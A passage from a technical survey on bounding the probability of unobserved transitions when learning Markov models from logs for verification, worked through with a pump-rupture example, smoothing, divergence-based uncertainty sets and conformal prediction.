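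All these settings also assume that the analyst knows which actions are available in each state and can observe exactly which state the system is in. Knowing the available actions matters because one untried action can change the answer as much as one unseen transition.

### Completing the support with a minimum probability

Suppose the pump can leave "running" by some exit that has not yet occurred. If the exit is possible, its probability is at least $p_{\min}$, so $n$ steps miss it with probability at most $(1-p_{\min})^n$. This is no more than δ if

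$$n \ge \frac{\ln\delta}{\ln(1-p_{\min})}.$$

The calculation uses the zero-count bound in reverse. The upper bound on an unseen transition's probability falls as the log grows, and once it drops below $p_{\min}$, the only possible value is 0.

Ashok and colleagues took this rule from Daca and colleagues' work on Markov chains and used it to identify end components in MDPs. Their algorithm assumes the worst about any probability that the observed successors don't account for, so the upper bound for the pump would stay at 1 until the rule had excluded further exits from "running". In one of their small examples, with $p_{\min}$ = 1/3 and δ = 0.1, six samples are enough.

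The formula applies to an exit chosen in advance. Certifying that nothing at all is missing takes more samples. Each possible successor has a probability of at least $p_{\min}$, and the probabilities sum to 1, so a state-action pair has at most $1/p_{\min}$ successors. The support is a fixed property of the pump, unlike the set of unseen outcomes, which depends on the log. The engineer can therefore use the union bound on it without being able to list it. Dividing δ among $1/p_{\min}$ successors gives each a share of $\delta p_{\min}$, and the requirement becomes

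$$n \ge \frac{\ln(\delta p_{\min})}{\ln(1-p_{\min})}.$$

| Assumed $p_{\min}$ | Steps to exclude one exit chosen in advance (δ = 0.05) | Steps to certify the whole support (δ = 0.05) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 29 | 51 |
| 0.05 | 59 | 117 |
| 0.01 | 299 | 757 |
| 0.001 | 2,995 | 9,899 |
| 0.0001 | 29,956 | 122,055 |

Dividing δ makes the bound only slightly loose in the worst case. If a pair has 100 equally likely successors, each with a probability of 0.01, about 4.8% of logs with 757 steps lack at least one of them.

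A larger model needs more samples per pair, because δ has to cover all its pairs. Ashok and colleagues give each transition the share

$$\delta_T = \frac{\delta\, p_{\min}}{\text{number of state-action pairs}}.$$

With 100 pairs and $p_{\min} = 0.01$, the requirement rises from 757 to 1,215 samples per pair. An analyst who doesn't know the number of states in advance can divide δ among successive batches of states. Kueffner and colleagues suggest, for example, reserving half of δ for the first 1,000 states, a quarter for the next 1,000, and so on.

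*PAC Statistical Model Checking of Mean Payoff in Discrete- and Continuous-Time MDP* (Agarwal, Guha and colleagues, 2022) extends the approach from reachability to long-run average reward. It also considers assuming that all successors have been observed and adding the chance of having missed one to the error probability. With 200 samples and $p_{\min} = 0.05$, the chance of missing a particular successor is at most 0.0035%. There can be at most 20 successors at this $p_{\min}$, so the chance of missing at least one is at most 0.07%.

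The engineer can often certify the support with fewer steps by splitting the log, as in the previous section. Suppose the first 1,000 steps define the set of known outcomes and the next 29,956 steps produce no others. If a possible outcome were missing from the set, its probability would be at least 0.0001, and the chance of not seeing it in those 29,956 steps would be at most 5%. The engineer can therefore conclude with 95% confidence that the set is complete after 30,956 steps instead of 122,055. If a new outcome does appear, the attempt fails, and another attempt needs an unused share of δ. No method can do much better, because a log shorter than 29,956 steps has more than a 5% chance of containing no exit when the exit's probability is 0.0001.

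Kueffner and colleagues describe another test, which uses confidence intervals for the observed successors. The analyst adds up their lower limits. Once the sum reaches $1-p_{\min}$, too little probability remains for another successor. (Strictly, the sum has to exceed $1-p_{\min}$, since a successor with a probability of exactly $p_{\min}$ would otherwise still fit.)

In an earlier statement of this test, Meggendorfer and colleagues require only a sum greater than $p_{\min}$. This is almost certainly a slip, because with $p_{\min} = 0.01$ the lower limit for normal flow alone would satisfy that condition after a few steps.

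The interval test needs many more samples than the counting formula when a pair has several common successors. If only one successor ever occurs, its exact lower limit is $\delta^{1/n}$, and the test needs exactly as many samples as the counting formula with the same δ. The pump has three common outcomes, whose frequencies each fluctuate by order $1/\sqrt n$, so their lower limits approach the true values slowly. For $p_{\min} = 0.01$, with δ divided among 100 possible successors, the pump would need about 55,000 steps to pass, compared with 757 by counting. For $p_{\min} = 0.0001$ it would need roughly a billion, compared with 122,055. Meggendorfer and colleagues point out that better confidence intervals reveal the graph sooner. This applies to the interval test but not to the counting formula, which doesn't use intervals.

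### What a wrong minimum does to the pump

Suppose the pump's engineer assumes that $p_{\min}$ is 0.01. The log has 1,000 steps, more than the 757 required, and contains three outcomes, so the engineer concludes with 95% confidence that no others exist. In the resulting model, the pump can never leave "running", so the model checker returns a rupture probability of 0 over an infinite horizon, although the true probability is 1.

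In 90.5% of tests, a log of 1,000 steps contains no rupture and the engineer reaches the same false conclusion. The 5% error probability holds only if the assumption is true, and here the rupture is 100 times less likely than the assumed minimum.

With $p_{\min} = 0.0001$, the assumption is true and the method works as intended. The engineer needs 29,956 steps to exclude the rupture alone, and the pump gets through that many without rupturing in only 5% of tests. In the rest, the rupture enters the model.

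The error probability rises quickly if the assumed minimum is too high. Suppose an exit has probability $p$, but the engineer stops after the number of steps that $p_{\min}$ requires for one exit, which is about $\ln(1/\delta)/p_{\min}$. The probability of missing the exit is then approximately

$$e^{-pn} \approx \delta^{\,p/p_{\min}}.$$

For δ = 0.05 and a log just long enough for the assumed minimum $p_{\min}$, the probability of never observing a transition is 22% if its true probability is half of $p_{\min}$, 74% if it is a tenth, and 97% if it is a hundredth. Setting $p_{\min}$ too low is safe but requires a longer log.

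The engineer therefore has to set $p_{\min}$ from knowledge of how the pump works, not from the log. The rarest outcome in the log has a frequency of 0.02. Using that as $p_{\min}$, only 342 steps would be needed to certify the support, but the calculation would be circular because it uses observed outcomes to set a minimum probability for unobserved ones.

### The cost of not knowing the graph

*Verification of Markov Decision Processes using Learning Algorithms* (Brázdil, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2014) gave the first method for checking infinite-horizon properties of MDPs from samples alone. The method requires the minimum transition probability $p_{\min}$ and upper limits on the number of states and actions, but it needs too many samples to be practical. According to Ashok and colleagues, it would have to simulate more than a billion steps before its first update on a toy example, and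 about $10^{338}$ on consensus, a benchmark with 272 states. An extended version, *Learning Algorithms for Verification of Markov Decision Processes* (2024), deliberately omits experiments and refers readers to tools built on the same ideas.

Ashok and colleagues reduced the number of samples needed by building a partial model from the counts, so that every sample could improve the bounds immediately. They tested their algorithm on 16 combinations of model and property, 11 with MDPs and 5 with stochastic games, in which a second player makes some of the choices. They ran each test for up to 30 minutes in each setting and measured the gap between the lower and upper bounds on the reachability probability, where a gap of 1 means that the bounds give no information.

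| Model | States | Gap with known numbers of successors | Gap with only $p_{\min}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| ij-3 | 7 | 0 | 0.002 |
| pacman | 498 | 0.0006 | 0.009 |
| zeroconf | 670 | 0.00007 | 0.059 |
| consensus | 272 | 0.009 | 0.171 |
| csma-2-2 | 1,038 | 0.001 | 0.285 |
| ij-10 | 1,023 | 0 | 0.541 |
| wlan-0 | 2,954 | 0 | 0.867 |
| philosophers-3 | 956 | 0 | 1 |
| firewire | 83,153 | 0.006 | 1 |

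Knowing the number of successors brought the gap below 0.01 in 15 of the 16 combinations, and to 0 in eight of those. With only $p_{\min}$, the gap fell below 0.1 in six combinations and stayed at 1 in five. In four of those five, the algorithm did not finish its first round of simulations.

The wlan-0 model shows where the difference comes from. The algorithm visited all 2,954 states in both settings. Given the number of successors of each state-action pair, it could stop looking for further transitions from a pair once it had observed that many. Given only $p_{\min}$, it had to keep sampling every pair in an end component until a missing exit became implausible, and many pairs came up too rarely for this. Ashok and colleagues name such rarely visited parts of otherwise well-connected systems as the next bottleneck.

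These figures are from early in this research. The program also divided δ incorrectly, as mentioned earlier, so some of the gaps may be too small. Kueffner and colleagues tested their more efficient methods only with known graphs, so their results don't measure how much of the difference between the two settings remains with these methods. Better statistics can't remove it entirely, because excluding even one exit takes about $\ln(1/\delta)/p_{\min}$ samples.

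Recent work still assumes that either the graph or $p_{\min}$ is known. In *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026) use transition probabilities estimated from samples to build "shields", which stop a learning agent from taking unsafe actions. They note that a Clopper-Pearson interval can't prove that a transition has probability zero, even if it never occurs in many samples. Their experiments assume either a known graph or a known $p_{\min}$.

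### Which assumption an engineer can defend

Ashok and colleagues call $p_{\min}$ a "relatively light assumption in many realistic scenarios" and give two examples from Daca and colleagues. Chemists typically know bounds on the rates of the reactions in a system. In PRISM, a widely used language for probabilistic models, the analyst can easily infer the minimum probability from the text of the model without constructing its states. Agarwal and colleagues add that one number is much easier to know than a whole graph.

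Bazille and colleagues, whom Kueffner and colleagues quote, argue instead that for systems with uncertain error rates, it is more realistic to assume that the list of successors is known. An engineer may know that a message can be lost, corrupted or delivered, but not how small the probability of corruption might be.

The pump resembles the faulty message channel more than the chemical reaction. To use $p_{\min} = 0.0001$, the engineer would have to argue that the casing either can't rupture at all or ruptures at least once in 10,000 steps on average. Nothing about metal fatigue suggests such a minimum. Engineers normally make a failure less likely without making it impossible, and each improvement brings its probability closer to the excluded range between 0 and $p_{\min}$. If a stronger casing reduced the rupture probability to 0.00001, the assumption would be false, and the engineer would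 see no rupture in 74% of tests with 29,956 steps and wrongly declare one impossible.

For a rare catastrophe, the objection that assuming $p_{\min}$ rules out the event in question is largely right. The objection is weaker where the probabilities come from the design. If a program makes all its random choices by flipping a fair coin, and each step of the model contains one flip, every possible transition has a probability of at least 1/2. This minimum applies only to the program's own choices, and not to events outside the model, such as a hardware fault that corrupts the program's memory.

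A list of successors can be incomplete, because it contains only the outcomes somebody thought of. If the engineer overlooks the rupture and counts three outcomes, a method that relies on the number of successors treats the graph as complete once all three have occurred. This happens within 150 steps in about 95% of logs, which is even quicker than the false proof with $p_{\min} = 0.01$. The method gives the engineer no reason to look for a fourth outcome, although a rupture during the test would show that the list was wrong.

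Listing impossible outcomes can also lead to a false answer. A support contains only outcomes with positive probability, but hazard lists usually contain everything conceivable. If the engineer lists a motor fire that is impossible, the checker treats it as possible and reports that the pump will eventually burn.

Listing an outcome that cannot happen can also make a system look safer than it is. For example, a standby pump might have failed to start in all 1,000 attempts because its starter is broken. If "starts" is listed with a positive probability and the system can keep trying, the checker calculates that the pump will eventually start with probability 1.

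*Robust Parameter Learning for Uncertain MDPs* (Schnitzer, Abate and Parker, 2026) explains why many methods nevertheless assume a fixed list of possible outcomes. For a reachability probability, a verifier can work directly with intervals that contain both 0 and positive values. More general temporal properties can depend on the graph itself, and if a transition's interval contains 0, the worst case can remove that transition from the graph. Methods that assume a known support can prevent this by replacing a lower limit of 0 with a tiny positive number. For the standby pump, this would rule out the correct explanation that the starter is broken.

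The list of possible outcomes alone determines the pump's infinite-horizon probability of failure, whatever the log contains. If an engineer adds "anything else" to the list and treats it as a failure, the probability is 1 as long as "anything else" has a positive probability, however small. If the engineer lists only the three known outcomes, the probability is 0.

An engineer who can't defend either assumption can still hold back part of the log to bound the missing mass. If the last 29,956 steps contain nothing new, the bound is 0.0001 per step. The engineer needs $p_{\min}$ only to lower that bound to 0.

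## Putting unseen outcomes into the model that is verified

A bound on the unseen probability affects the verification result only if the engineer builds it into the model. The engineer can replace the learned probability of 0 with one positive number, or give the checker a range of distributions and have it use the worst one. Unless stated otherwise, the examples below use the first pump's log of 1,000 steps (900 normal, 80 low-flow and 20 restart), with rupture listed as a fourth possible outcome.

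### Smoothing

Add-one smoothing replaces the relative frequency of each of the $d$ listed outcomes by

$$\hat p_x = \frac{N_x+1}{n+d}.$$

For the pump, this gives probabilities of 901/1,004 for normal flow, 81/1,004 for low flow, 21/1,004 for a restart and 1/1,004, or about 0.1%, for a rupture. The result is an ordinary Markov model, so any model checker can analyse it.

Laplace derived the formula for two outcomes using what Mourtada describes as an early Bayesian argument. If every distribution over the listed outcomes is equally plausible before the test, the formula gives the average probability of each outcome given the log, so it is an estimate and not an upper limit. A pump with a rupture probability just above 1/1,004 produces a log with no ruptures in 37% of tests, so an engineer who used the smoothed value as a limit could be wrong 37% of the time instead of 5%.

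The added constant doesn't have to be 1. Hao and colleagues describe the general form for Markov chains, which adds a constant β to the count of every transition. They note that, for independent draws, a variant with β = 3/4 has the lowest worst-case error as measured by relative entropy (Kullback-Leibler divergence). For the pump, a β of 1/2 gives the rupture a probability of 0.05%, and a β of 3/4 gives 0.07%. To reach the zero-count bound of 0.299%, the engineer would have to add about 3 to every count.

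The formula also depends on the length of the list, so adding 999 conceivable outcomes would halve the smoothed rupture probability to 0.05%. If the pump has a second action that nobody has tried, all its counts are 0, and smoothing gives each of its four listed outcomes a probability of 1/4. The checker then uses a rupture probability of 25% without any evidence for it.

Statisticians often judge smoothing by relative entropy,

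$$\mathrm{KL}(P,\hat P) = \sum_x p_x\ln\frac{p_x}{\hat p_x},$$

where $P$ is the true distribution and $\hat P$ the estimate. Mourtada considers it appropriate that a wrong estimate of 0 makes this infinite, because such a forecast severely understates the uncertainty. However, any positive estimate removes the infinity, and the remaining penalty grows only with the logarithm of the error. Suppose one model puts the pump's rupture probability at one in a billion, which is 100,000 times too low, and another puts it at 1/1,004, about ten times too high. If both have the other outcomes in the right proportions, their relative entropies are 0.0011 and 0.0007. Over 10,000 steps, the first model predicts a rupture with probability 0.001% and the second with probability 99.995%, compared with a true value of 63%. A small relative entropy is therefore no evidence that a model is safe to verify.

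Add-one smoothing is close to the best possible on average, but Mourtada proved that any estimator with this property has a larger error than necessary at very high confidence. His remedy is to smooth more when the permitted error probability is smaller. He replaces the added 1 by

$$\lambda_\delta = \max\left\{1,\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{d}\right\}$$

and proves a bound on the relative entropy that fails with probability at most 4δ. For the pump, 95% confidence means δ = 0.0125 and a smoothed rupture probability of 0.11%. At 99.9% confidence it rises to 0.21%, still well below the corresponding zero-count bound of 0.69%. (The theorem's error bound contains a factor of 110,000, so it has no numerical use for a log of this size.)

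The gap arises because smoothing must produce a single distribution. Mourtada illustrates this with a system that either always produces outcome 1 or sometimes produces one particular outcome among the other $d-1$, with probability $\ln(1/\delta)/n$. In the second case, there is still a probability of about δ that the log contains only outcome 1. Such a log does not show which other outcome is possible, so the estimator has to divide a small amount of probability among all of them, and the one that can happen gets only a fraction of it.

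If the list is exactly right, we can bound the error that smoothing causes in the checker's final answer. Suppose two Markov chains have the same supports, and in each state the probability of any event differs by at most $h$ between them. We can then simulate the chains side by side so that their next steps disagree with probability at most $h$. Their reachability probabilities therefore differ by at most $h$ times the expected number of steps before one of the chains fails or enters a state from which failure is impossible. The supports must match because otherwise failure might be impossible from a state in one chain and possible from the same state in the other.

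For the pump that the operator retires with probability 0.01 per step, the smoothed and true rupture probabilities differ by 0.0009 per step, and the smoothed chain runs for 91 steps on average. This gives a bound of 8.15 percentage points. The smoothed chain's answer is 9.06% and the true answer is 0.99%, a difference of 8.07 points, so the bound is nearly exact here. But the engineer doesn't know the true probabilities and has to bound $h$ from the data. Guaranteeing an error below 10 points with Hoeffding's inequality would take about 2.8 million steps.

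### Sending leftover probability to the worst case

Ashok and colleagues do not commit to one distribution. They compute a lower limit for the probability of each successor in the log and assume the worst about whatever probability is left over. If each limit has an error probability of $\delta_T$, Hoeffding's inequality gives

$$\hat T(s,a,t) = \max\left(0,\ \frac{n(s,a,t)}{n(s,a)} - \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta_T)}{2\,n(s,a)}}\right).$$

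Let $L(t)$ and $U(t)$ be lower and upper bounds on the probability of reaching the target states from $t$. The update replaces the usual step of value iteration by

$$\hat L(s,a) = \sum_t \hat T(s,a,t)\,L(t),$$

$$\hat U(s,a) = \sum_t \hat T(s,a,t)\,U(t) + \left(1-\sum_t \hat T(s,a,t)\right).$$

The sums cover only observed successors. The lower bound treats the leftover probability as leading to a state that can't reach the target, which has value 0. The upper bound treats it as leading straight to the target, which has value 1. If the target is failure, the upper bound is therefore valid whatever the unseen successors are, provided that the lower limits are correct.

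Their example is an action that leads to the target or to a dead end with probability 1/2 each. In five samples, the system reached the target once and the dead end four times. With $\delta_T = 0.1$, the formula subtracts 0.48 from each frequency. The lower limit is 0 for the target, because 0.2 is less than 0.48, and 0.32 for the dead end. The dead end has the value 0, so the upper bound is

$$0.32\cdot 0 + (1-0.32)\cdot 1 = 0.68,$$

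and the lower bound is 0. The true value of 0.5 lies between them. After 500 samples, the subtraction is below 0.05, and the bounds are about 0.45 and 0.55 if the two outcomes were equally frequent.

For the pump, if δ = 0.05 is divided equally among the four listed outcomes, the amount subtracted is 0.047. The lower limits are then 0.853 for normal flow, 0.033 for low flow and 0 for a restart. The remaining probability of 0.114 goes to failure at every step, which is 38 times the zero-count bound. Over an infinite horizon, the update becomes $U = 0.886\,U + 0.114$, whose only solution is $U = 1$.

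Most of the leftover probability reflects uncertainty about how the observed outcomes share the probability, not about unseen outcomes, but the method counts all of it as possible failure. The leftover probability is still 5.0% with Clopper-Pearson limits instead of Hoeffding's. If the engineer had named the three harmless outcomes in advance and treated "one of these three" as a single event, that event would have occurred in all 1,000 steps. The lower limit on its probability would be $0.05^{1/1000}$, or 99.7%, leaving only 0.299%.

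When the successors are known, Ashok and colleagues tighten the upper bound by giving the leftover probability the largest upper bound among those successors instead of the value 1. If all successors of an action have upper bounds of at most 0.2, for example, a leftover of 11.4% adds at most 2.3 percentage points to the failure probability instead of 11.4. This does not tighten the bound for "running" if the rupture is among the known successors, because the rupture has the value 1. If the rupture is missing from them, the method assigns the leftover probability to a harmless outcome, and the upper bound can be too low.

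An interval model avoids much of the pessimism by also giving each transition an upper limit. To find the worst case, the checker assigns every successor its lower limit, then adds the remaining probability to the most dangerous successor until it reaches its upper limit, then to the next most dangerous, and so on. With two-sided Clopper-Pearson limits and δ divided among four outcomes, the rupture can receive at most 0.51%, and the rest goes to the harmless outcomes. This limit is higher than 0.299% because the ranges for all four outcomes must be correct at the same time.

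### Two directions of relative entropy

Intervals limit each probability separately. An uncertainty set can instead contain every distribution within some distance of the observed frequencies, and at each step the checker uses the distribution from that set that makes failure most likely. The distance measure determines whether an unseen outcome can have nonzero probability.

Let $\hat P$ now be the unsmoothed frequencies. The most obvious choice, the set of all $P$ with $\mathrm{KL}(P,\hat P)\le r$, excludes every $P$ that gives the rupture a positive probability, however large $r$ is. Since $\hat P$ gives the rupture probability 0, the relative entropy of any such $P$ is infinite. A checker using this set would account for errors in the 90%, 8% and 2% but still return a rupture probability of 0, which makes the result look robust although the original mistake is still there.

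If the arguments are in the other order, the condition is

$$\mathrm{KL}(\hat P,P)=\sum_x\hat p_x\ln\frac{\hat p_x}{p_x}\le r.$$

Outcomes with $\hat p_x = 0$ add nothing to this sum. They matter only because any probability they receive has to come from the observed outcomes. Suppose $P$ gives the unseen outcomes a total of $\varepsilon$. By Jensen's inequality (the average of a logarithm is at most the logarithm of the average), the sum is at least $-\ln(1-\varepsilon)$, and it equals this if $P$ scales all observed frequencies down by the same factor. The unseen total can therefore be as large as

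$$\varepsilon = 1-e^{-r}.$$

With $r = \ln(1/\delta)/n$, this becomes $1-\delta^{1/n}$, which is exactly the zero-count bound.

The probability of the log under $P$ divided by its probability under $\hat P$ is $e^{-n\,\mathrm{KL}(\hat P,P)}$, so the set with this radius contains every distribution that makes the log at least δ times as probable as the best-fitting distribution does. If $P$ gives the rupture probability $p$ and scales down the probabilities of the observed outcomes proportionally, the ratio is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this ratio equal to δ gives the zero-count bound, which explains the match.

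This radius is large enough for one event named in advance but not for the whole distribution. The frequencies of normal flow, low flow and restarts also vary by chance, and the true distribution has to be in the set despite all these errors together. A classical inequality that Mourtada cites guarantees this with probability at least 1 − δ if

$$r = \frac{d\ln(n+1)+\ln(1/\delta)}{n}.$$

For the pump this is 0.031, so the rupture can have a probability of up to 3.0%. More recent work removes the factor $\ln(n+1)$, and Mourtada's version has radius $(6d+6\ln(1/\delta))/n$. Because its constants are larger, it gives a higher limit for the pump, 4.1%, and it gives the lower limit only after about 17,000 steps. The interval model's limit of 0.51% is much lower than either, so an engineer whose main concern is one rare failure has little reason to use these sets.

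### Which distances allow unseen outcomes

Love and Bayraksan, in *Phi-Divergence Constrained Ambiguous Stochastic Programs*, worked out which other distances have this problem. Their subject is optimization under uncertain probabilities, where planners choose the decision with the lowest cost under the worst distribution in a set. They consider distances of the form

$$\sum_x \hat p_x\,\varphi\!\left(\frac{p_x}{\hat p_x}\right),$$

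where φ is a convex function with $\varphi(1)=0$. An outcome with $\hat p_x=0$ and $p_x=\varepsilon$ contributes $\varepsilon$ times the limit of $\varphi(t)/t$ as $t$ grows. If the limit is infinite, the set excludes every unseen outcome. If it is finite, the set allows them some probability. In Love and Bayraksan's terms, such a distance can "pop" an outcome. A distance can "suppress" an outcome if the set may contain distributions that give probability 0 to something in the data.

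They also give the usual large-sample radius, which is $\varphi''(1)/(2n)$ times the 95% point of a chi-squared distribution with $d-1$ degrees of freedom. That point is 7.81 for four outcomes. The last column of the table uses this radius for the pump.

| Distance | Unseen outcome can become possible | Observed outcome can become impossible | Highest rupture probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\mathrm{KL}(P,\hat P)$ | No | Yes | 0 |
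| Modified chi-squared, $\sum(p-\hat p)^2/\hat p$ | No | Yes | 0 |
| J-divergence (both KL directions added) | No | No | 0 |
| $\mathrm{KL}(\hat P,P)$, or Burg entropy | Yes | No | 0.39% |
| Chi-squared, $\sum(p-\hat p)^2/p$ | Yes | No | 0.78% |
| Hellinger, $\sum(\sqrt p-\sqrt{\hat p})^2$ | Yes | Yes | 0.20% |
| L1 (variation distance), $\sum\lvert p-\hat p\rvert$ | Yes | Yes | Formula does not apply |

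The Hellinger figure shows that the large-sample radius is unsafe for rare outcomes. If the true rupture probability were 0.2%, 13.5% of logs would contain no rupture, and the Hellinger set built from any such log would exclude the true distribution. The error probability would be at least 13.5% instead of 5%. The formula relies on each outcome's count being roughly normally distributed, and an outcome with an expected count of 2 is too rare for that.

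Burg entropy and the chi-squared distance are the two that suit logged data, because an outcome in the log is certainly possible and one missing from it may be possible. Love and Bayraksan point out that several other papers call Burg entropy "Kullback-Leibler divergence", so an engineer has to check the formula to know whether a set allows unseen outcomes.

Love and Bayraksan also prove that only the highest-loss outcome can pop. In a safety check, all the unseen probability goes to the worst listed failure, and, unlike in smoothing, adding harmless outcomes to the list doesn't reduce that failure's share. A longer list can still enlarge the set by increasing $d$ in the formula for the radius.

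They suggest using a distance that cannot pop outcomes when the possible outcomes are known only from observation and the problem is poorly understood in theory. This may suit a planner who has no cost figures for unseen outcomes. It is the wrong advice for a safety check, because poor understanding of the system makes an unlisted failure more plausible, and the recommended distances would give that failure a probability of 0.

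### L1 and Wasserstein balls

The L1 distance adds up the absolute differences between two distributions. Moving probability $h$ from one outcome to another changes two terms by $h$ each, so a ball of radius $2h$ allows an unseen outcome a probability of up to $h$. The worst case is easy to compute. For the pump, the checker moves $h$ from the harmless outcomes to the rupture.

To choose $h$, the engineer can use the fact that half the L1 distance equals the largest difference in the probability of any event. Four outcomes form 14 events, leaving out the impossible event and the certain one. Applying Hoeffding's inequality to each with an error probability of δ/14 gives

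$$h=\sqrt{\frac{\ln(14/\delta)}{2n}},$$

or 5.3% for the pump. This is about 18 times the zero-count bound, mainly because Hoeffding's inequality is so loose for rare events.

An L1 ball can also be too permissive by including distributions that give an observed outcome zero probability. Suppose a stuck controller recovers only through a sensor restart, which occurred in 20 of 1,000 steps. A ball that allows 5.3% of the probability to move contains distributions with no restarts, so in the worst case the controller stays stuck forever. A set based on $\mathrm{KL}(\hat P,P)$ excludes these distributions, because the divergence is infinite when $P$ gives an observed outcome zero probability.

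φ-divergences depend on how much probability moves from the observed outcomes to new ones but not on where it goes, as *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024) points out. The Wasserstein distance depends on both. It is the smallest total of probability times distance needed to turn one distribution into the other, so the analyst has to define the distance between any two outcomes. *Data-driven distributionally robust optimization* explains that the radius of a Wasserstein set around the observed distribution controls how cautious the result is, and that a radius of 0 leaves only the observed distribution.

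If the nearest observed outcome is at a distance $D$ from the rupture and has enough probability to supply, a Wasserstein ball of radius $\rho$ allows the rupture a probability of up to

$$\frac{\rho}{D}.$$

Suppose the engineer measures distance by repair cost, and a rupture costs €50,000 more than any ordinary outcome. With a radius of €50, the rupture can have a probability of at most 0.1%. If the difference were €100,000, the limit would fall to 0.05%, even though the log contains no new evidence that ruptures are less likely. In general, the limit is lower for failures that are less like the outcomes in the log.

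This suits a planner who wants to limit the expected cost, because a rare but expensive outcome can add at most €50 to it in either case. It does not work for limiting the probability of failure unless the radius grows with the distance. To include every rupture probability up to the zero-count bound of 0.299%, the radius must be at least €150 in the first case and €299 in the second, and dividing that minimum radius by the distance gives 0.299% again. If the engineer sets the distance between any two different outcomes to 1, the Wasserstein distance becomes half the L1 distance, and the pump's limit is 5.3% again.

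### An outcome for "anything else"

All these sets can give probability only to outcomes the engineer has included in the model. To cover a rupture nobody listed, the engineer can add a state called "anything else" and treat it as a failure. Every state-action pair gets a transition to this state, with a probability between 0 and an upper limit on the pair's missing mass. For the first pump, the limit from the held-back half of the log is 0.60%. For an action nobody has tried, the range is 0 to 1.

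The limit depends on how much data each action has, which affects the choice of controller. If the engineer had run the pump at half speed for only 100 steps, with no new outcomes in the last 50, the limit for that action would be 5.8%. A checker searching for the controller with the lowest worst-case failure probability would avoid half speed, even if that speed is gentler on the casing. Only more tests at half speed could change this result.

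Treating every new outcome as a failure can be far too pessimistic. The second pump produces many harmless fault codes, and its limit of 2.9% per step covers all new codes, dangerous or not. The engineer can instead count only the new codes that stop the flow, as with the Good-Turing estimate. If one of the 500 held-back steps produced such a code, the one-sided Clopper-Pearson limit is 0.95%. The harmless new codes then need their own transition, to a state whose later behaviour the engineer can justify.

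*Conformal Prediction Beyond the Seen* (Noorani, Kiyani and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar outcome for language models that users can only sample. Conformal prediction returns a set of possible answers that contains the correct one with a chosen probability, called the coverage. The correct answer may not be among the samples, so the set may also include the label "Everything Else". A set with this label always counts as correct but tells the user very little, so the aim is to include the label as seldom as possible.

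The method gives each answer a score and includes in the set those that score below a threshold. An observed answer $y$ scores 1 minus its estimated probability, and "Everything Else" scores 2 minus the Good-Turing estimate of the missing mass. The set therefore includes "Everything Else" only if it also includes every observed answer. A larger share of singletons in the sample lowers the label's score, which makes its inclusion more likely. The threshold comes from separate questions with known answers.

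The coverage guarantee holds even if the Good-Turing estimate is inaccurate. The threshold set from the calibration questions makes up for a poor estimate, though the label then appears more often than necessary. The guarantee requires the new question to be exchangeable with the calibration questions, meaning that their order carries no information. It holds on average over questions, not for each one.

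Noorani and colleagues tested the method with two open language models on arithmetic word problems (GSM8K), questions about dates and questions about geometric shapes. They compared it with two earlier methods, Conformal Language Modeling (CLM) and SCOPE-Gen, and gave all three the same average number of samples. They had to add the label to both earlier methods.

| Questions (target coverage) | Sets with "Everything Else", new method | CLM | SCOPE-Gen |
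|---|---|---|---|
| Geometric shapes (60%) | 7% | 40% | 38% |
| Arithmetic (95%) | 16% | 70% | 61% |
| Dates (70%) | 25% | 32% | 51% |

They also use the missing mass to decide when to stop sampling. If $\Phi_2$ answers have appeared exactly twice in $t$ samples, they estimate that one more sample will lower the missing mass by $2\Phi_2/t^2$. They stop when this estimate falls below a threshold. For the second pump, with three codes seen twice, the estimated gain is 0.0006 percentage points per step. For the first pump it is 0, so the rule would end the test with the rupture still unseen.

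*Conformal Inference for Open-Set and Imbalanced Classification* (2025) tests directly whether the next label will be new. It divides the permitted error among three decisions: which known labels to include, whether to rule out known labels altogether, and whether to rule out a new label. The simplest test for a new label uses only the number of singletons, $\Phi_1$. If the next outcome is new, the $n+1$ outcomes together contain $\Phi_1+1$ singletons. Since any order is equally likely, the probability that one of these comes last is

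$$\frac{\Phi_1+1}{n+1}.$$

For the first pump this is 1/1,001, or about 0.1%. An engineer who allows an error probability of 5% for this decision can leave "anything else" out of the prediction for the next step, but one who allows only 0.01% has to keep it in.

Both methods limit how often a prediction is wrong on average over repeated samples. They don't give an upper limit on the missing mass of the particular log, so neither can be used to bound a transition probability in a verified model. The method of Noorani and colleagues also needs at least $1/\alpha-1$ calibration examples for an error rate of α, because with fewer the threshold is infinite and every prediction set includes "Everything Else". If α is set to the pump's rupture probability of 0.0001, the method needs at least 9,999 examples.

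## From a bound on one step to a bound on a whole run

The limits in the previous sections apply to a single step, but the operator needs to know how likely the pump is to rupture during a run. A small limit per step can become a large one over a long run. How fast it grows depends partly on whether the engineer counts steps or whole runs.

### Growth with the horizon

Suppose a run visits a state $H$ times and the failure probability on each visit is at most $u$. The system survives all the visits with probability at least $(1-u)^H$, so the probability of failure is at most

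$$1-(1-u)^H \le Hu.$$

The simpler limit $Hu$ is accurate while it is small and useless once it exceeds 1.

The zero-count bound $u_n$ solves $(1-u_n)^n=\delta$. After a log of $n$ clean steps, the limit for the whole run is therefore

$$1-(1-u_n)^H = 1-\delta^{H/n},$$

which depends only on how long the run is compared with the log. The table uses the pump's log of 1,000 clean steps and δ = 0.05.

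| Steps in the run | Upper limit | $Hu$ | True rupture probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.89% | 0.90% | 0.03% |
| 10 | 2.95% | 2.99% | 0.10% |
| 100 | 25.9% | 29.9% | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 95% | Above 100% | 9.5% |
| 10,000 | Practically 100% | Above 100% | 63% |

The 95% confidence applies to the whole table at once, because every limit in it follows from the same bound, a rupture probability of at most 0.299% per step. For a run as long as the log, the limit is 1 − δ, whatever the log's length. For a run of 10,000 steps, the limit is only about one part in ten trillion below 100%.

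To certify a rupture probability of at most 1% over 10,000 steps, the engineer needs $1-\delta^{H/n}\le 0.01$, so $n$ must be about 298 times $H$, or about 3 million steps without a rupture. A pump that only just meets the 1% requirement has a 5% chance of passing this test. The chance rises to 22% for a pump with a true risk of 0.5% per run, and to 74% for one with a risk of 0.1%. A manufacturer who wants a good chance of passing therefore needs a pump about ten times safer than the requirement.

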